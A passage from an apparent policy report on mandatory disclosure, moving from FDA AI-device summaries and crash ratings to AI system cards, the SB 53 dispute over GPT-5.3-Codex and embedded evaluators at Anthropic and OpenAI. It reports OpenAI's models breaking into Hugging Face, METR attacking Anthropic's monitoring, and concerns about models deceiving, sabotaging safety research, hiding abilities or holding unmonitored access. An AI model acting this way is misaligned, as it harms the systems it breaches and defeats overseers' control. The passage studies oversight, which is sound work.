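Compliance was even lower among California's data brokers, which trade in information about people they have no direct relationship with. Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Without Remedy*, checked all 522 brokers on the state's register. Only 9% fully met the duty to publish figures on the privacy requests they had received. About 53% had published figures for the two most common kinds of request, and compliance had improved slightly over time. The researchers blame unclear rules, limited enforcement and brokers' freedom to decide how to comply.

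The EU's planned database of high-risk AI systems should help in the same way, because it will include vendors that claim an exemption. It will miss vendors that never register, but researchers could look for them by comparing the database with the products that vendors advertise.

### What the FDA's summaries leave out

The FDA publishes a summary for most of the medical devices it authorises, but the summaries often omit what a hospital would need to know about an AI product.

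Wu and colleagues (2021), in *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, read the summaries for 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. Fifty-nine summaries did not give the number of patients in the test, and the median among the rest was 300. Only 17 mentioned checking performance in demographic groups, and 93 did not report testing at more than one site. Testing at several sites matters because a model can perform much worse in a new hospital, as the Michigan sepsis study showed.

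Later reviews found many of the same gaps. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) covered 692 devices and found that 3.6% of the summaries gave patients' race or ethnicity and fewer than a fifth gave their ages. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored about a thousand summaries on 17 items and found an average score of 3.3. Scores rose by less than one point after regulators issued guidance on good practice in 2021.

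These studies show that a hospital often can't use the public documents to compare two products, or to check whether either maker tested on patients like the hospital's own. They don't show that the devices were poorly tested, because a figure missing from a summary may still be in the file that the FDA reviewed. Local Law 144 makes comparison easier in one narrow respect, because it prescribes the exact ratio, so two audits on similar data at least measure the same thing. When a law requires only "a summary of the evidence", the company can choose which evidence to include.

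### Crash ratings

Car safety provides the best evidence that published results can change a product. The US government has published crash-test results since the late 1970s, and since 2007 it has required new cars to show the ratings on their window stickers. The government carries out or commissions the tests, so manufacturers cannot choose easier ones. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, publishes its own ratings based on tougher tests. No law requires those ratings, but they offer a useful way to test whether publishing results changes cars.

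In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began crash tests in which the driver's-side front corner of a car hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 cars earned one of the top two ratings. By 2016, according to the institute, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of them earned the top rating.

The institute then crashed seven small SUVs on the passenger's side, which it had not been rating. All seven had the top rating on the driver's side, but only one did well enough to have earned it on the passenger's side. Two of the models had visibly different structures on the two sides. The best explanation is that manufacturers were designing for the published test. General progress in engineering might have made cars stronger anyway, but it can't easily explain why manufacturers would protect one front seat better than the other in the same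 car.

That is strong evidence that the ratings changed the cars, though seven models is a small sample. The evidence that ratings saved lives is weaker. The IIHS has found that a driver in a car with the top rating in its older frontal test was 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than a driver in a car with the lowest rating. Such comparisons show that the test reflects real differences in risk, but they don't establish how many deaths publication prevented, because cautious people may buy safer cars, and regulation and pressure from insurers also affected car design.

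The evidence that Los Angeles County's restaurant hygiene grades reduced illness is weaker than it first appeared. The county made restaurants display their grades from 1998, and Jin and Leslie (2003) found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness then fell by about 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reanalysed the data and found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness. They concluded that a salmonella outbreak before the grades began accounted for the apparent improvement.

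The crash tests suggest that an outsider should run a common test of hiring tools and publish results that buyers can compare. However, if the test covered race and sex but not age, vendors would have a reason to reduce only the biases it measured and leave bias against older applicants unaddressed, much as some carmakers did not improve protection for the passenger.

### System cards and the transparency index

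Frontier developers usually publish a system card when they release a major model, but before California's law some published them late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card and said that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. A card published weeks after release can still help researchers, but customers have already started using the model without it.

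These companies had voluntarily promised transparency, and no law then required a card for each release. California's SB 53 now requires a release report, so a company that wants to release a model without one has to argue that the law doesn't cover the model. It might say, as OpenAI did about GPT-4.1, that the model isn't a frontier model.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about their data, computing power, models and the effects of their products. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the average score was 40 across 13 companies, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

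The index's fall from 58 to 40 overstates the change in behaviour, because the 2025 edition revised the questions and added new companies. Some of the decline seems real, since Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, but Meta's two scores are also based on different questions. Comparing companies within one year is more informative. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer almost all the questions and stay in business, although IBM sells mainly to other businesses and has less to lose from disclosure than a frontier developer. The index measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is true or the model is safe.

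### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early public dispute under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released with a system card in February 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The company's safety framework called for extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

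The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, so OpenAI would have broken the law if the allegation is true. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

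OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had used the system card to clarify what it meant. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns on AI policy, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the wording before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public tests of how well models complete tasks alone. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies.

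In February, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding against OpenAI had been announced when Nolan reported the dispute. Any penalty could reach millions of dollars.

Because the framework and the system card were public, a small group with no access to the company could compare them and raise a specific objection within days. But outsiders could not tell from these documents whether the model had the disputed ability, because the evidence for that included internal expert judgments. Only a regulator, or someone else with access to that evidence, could decide who was right. The dispute also shows a weakness in letting companies write their own triggers. If OpenAI could clarify a condition in the same document that announced the release, the framework gave outsiders little warning of how the company would read that condition.

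### Evaluators inside the companies

Since 2026, some developers have let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish what they find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls these embedded assessments and compares them with on-site inspections at banks and nuclear plants. METR did the first one at Anthropic in March 2026, when it spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring system, as described earlier.

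After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluators could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. The evaluators also had too much material to analyze themselves in that time, so they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

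Anthropic announced a longer arrangement in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites security and commercial secrecy as reasons not to publish all its safety evidence. Instead, the company shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's staff. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their publications. It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

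OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay may be harmless if it lets the company fix a security fault, but it would do more damage if the report was about a model that customers were already using.

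The agreements are voluntary, but an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks.

### When the missing evidence matters

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much can depend on unpublished material. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the October review, predates the new access terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto or redact what they wrote. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its comments.

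The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

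METR's second review, in November, followed an assessment inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews and access to internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times that rate. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

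Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and it said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence fairly represented the central estimate, but left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was.

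The difference matters for re-assessment because a developer's framework ties its precautions to thresholds. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can't check this, but they know that an evaluator who saw the private evidence was less sure than the company that the threshold hadn't been crossed. They know about the redactions because METR's terms let it disclose them and state whether its findings depended on hidden information.

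Redactions are not always this important. METR said of its *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), the joint report on four developers, that nothing it had to leave out was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. A short statement like this reveals no trade secrets and lets readers judge how far to trust a summary.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and the loss of the veto answers part of the complaint. METR has also published criticism of Anthropic. But six people are a small team for a company of Anthropic's size, and a voluntary agreement gives them no power to order a fix.

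Some evidence suggests that reviews change what a company writes. In May, METR (2026) found that a conclusion in Anthropic's February risk report lacked adequate support, and expected the company to revise the public version. The March exercise found weaknesses in the monitoring itself. It is much harder to establish whether these reviews have made the models safer, because nobody can observe how the same company would have behaved without evaluators.

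### Harm from publication

The studies of hiring audits, FDA summaries and the transparency index do not document a stolen trade secret or an attack traced to a published result. This is weak reassurance, because the studies mostly counted disclosures, and a company that loses a secret may never learn how. Companies also remove the riskiest details before publishing. The summaries they publish now therefore seem to have caused few visible problems of this kind, but this is little evidence of what would happen if developers published everything.

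The best-documented harm from required publication comes from medicine, and it doesn't involve revealing secrets. New York State began publishing death rates for heart-bypass surgery around 1990. Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported that the death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, fell by 41% between 1989 and 1992. A surgeon can improve a published death rate by providing better care, but also by turning away the sickest patients if the adjustment doesn't fully account for how ill they are.

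*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which published such figures, with those in other states. It found that surgery shifted towards healthier patients and that outcomes became worse overall, particularly for the sickest. The comparison with other states makes this better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but the study covers the early years of the policy, and other researchers have reached more favourable conclusions about New York.

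A hiring-tool vendor could respond similarly to published ratios, by steering customers away from jobs on which the tool performs badly or by sending applicants with unusual careers to a slow manual queue that the statistics leave out. An auditor would have to check both the figures and who is missing from them.

The effect of required publication on candour seems to depend on the rules. Under Local Law 144, some employers paid for audits and then hid them. Anthropic's August report, by contrast, disclosed several of the company's own mistakes. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists among them agents that had unmonitored access to sensitive resources and a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic knew that METR would read the fuller version, so leaving out an embarrassing fact carried some risk of exposure. A New York employer that hid a bad audit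 probably faced less risk, because the agency had reviewed 32 companies and found only one problem.
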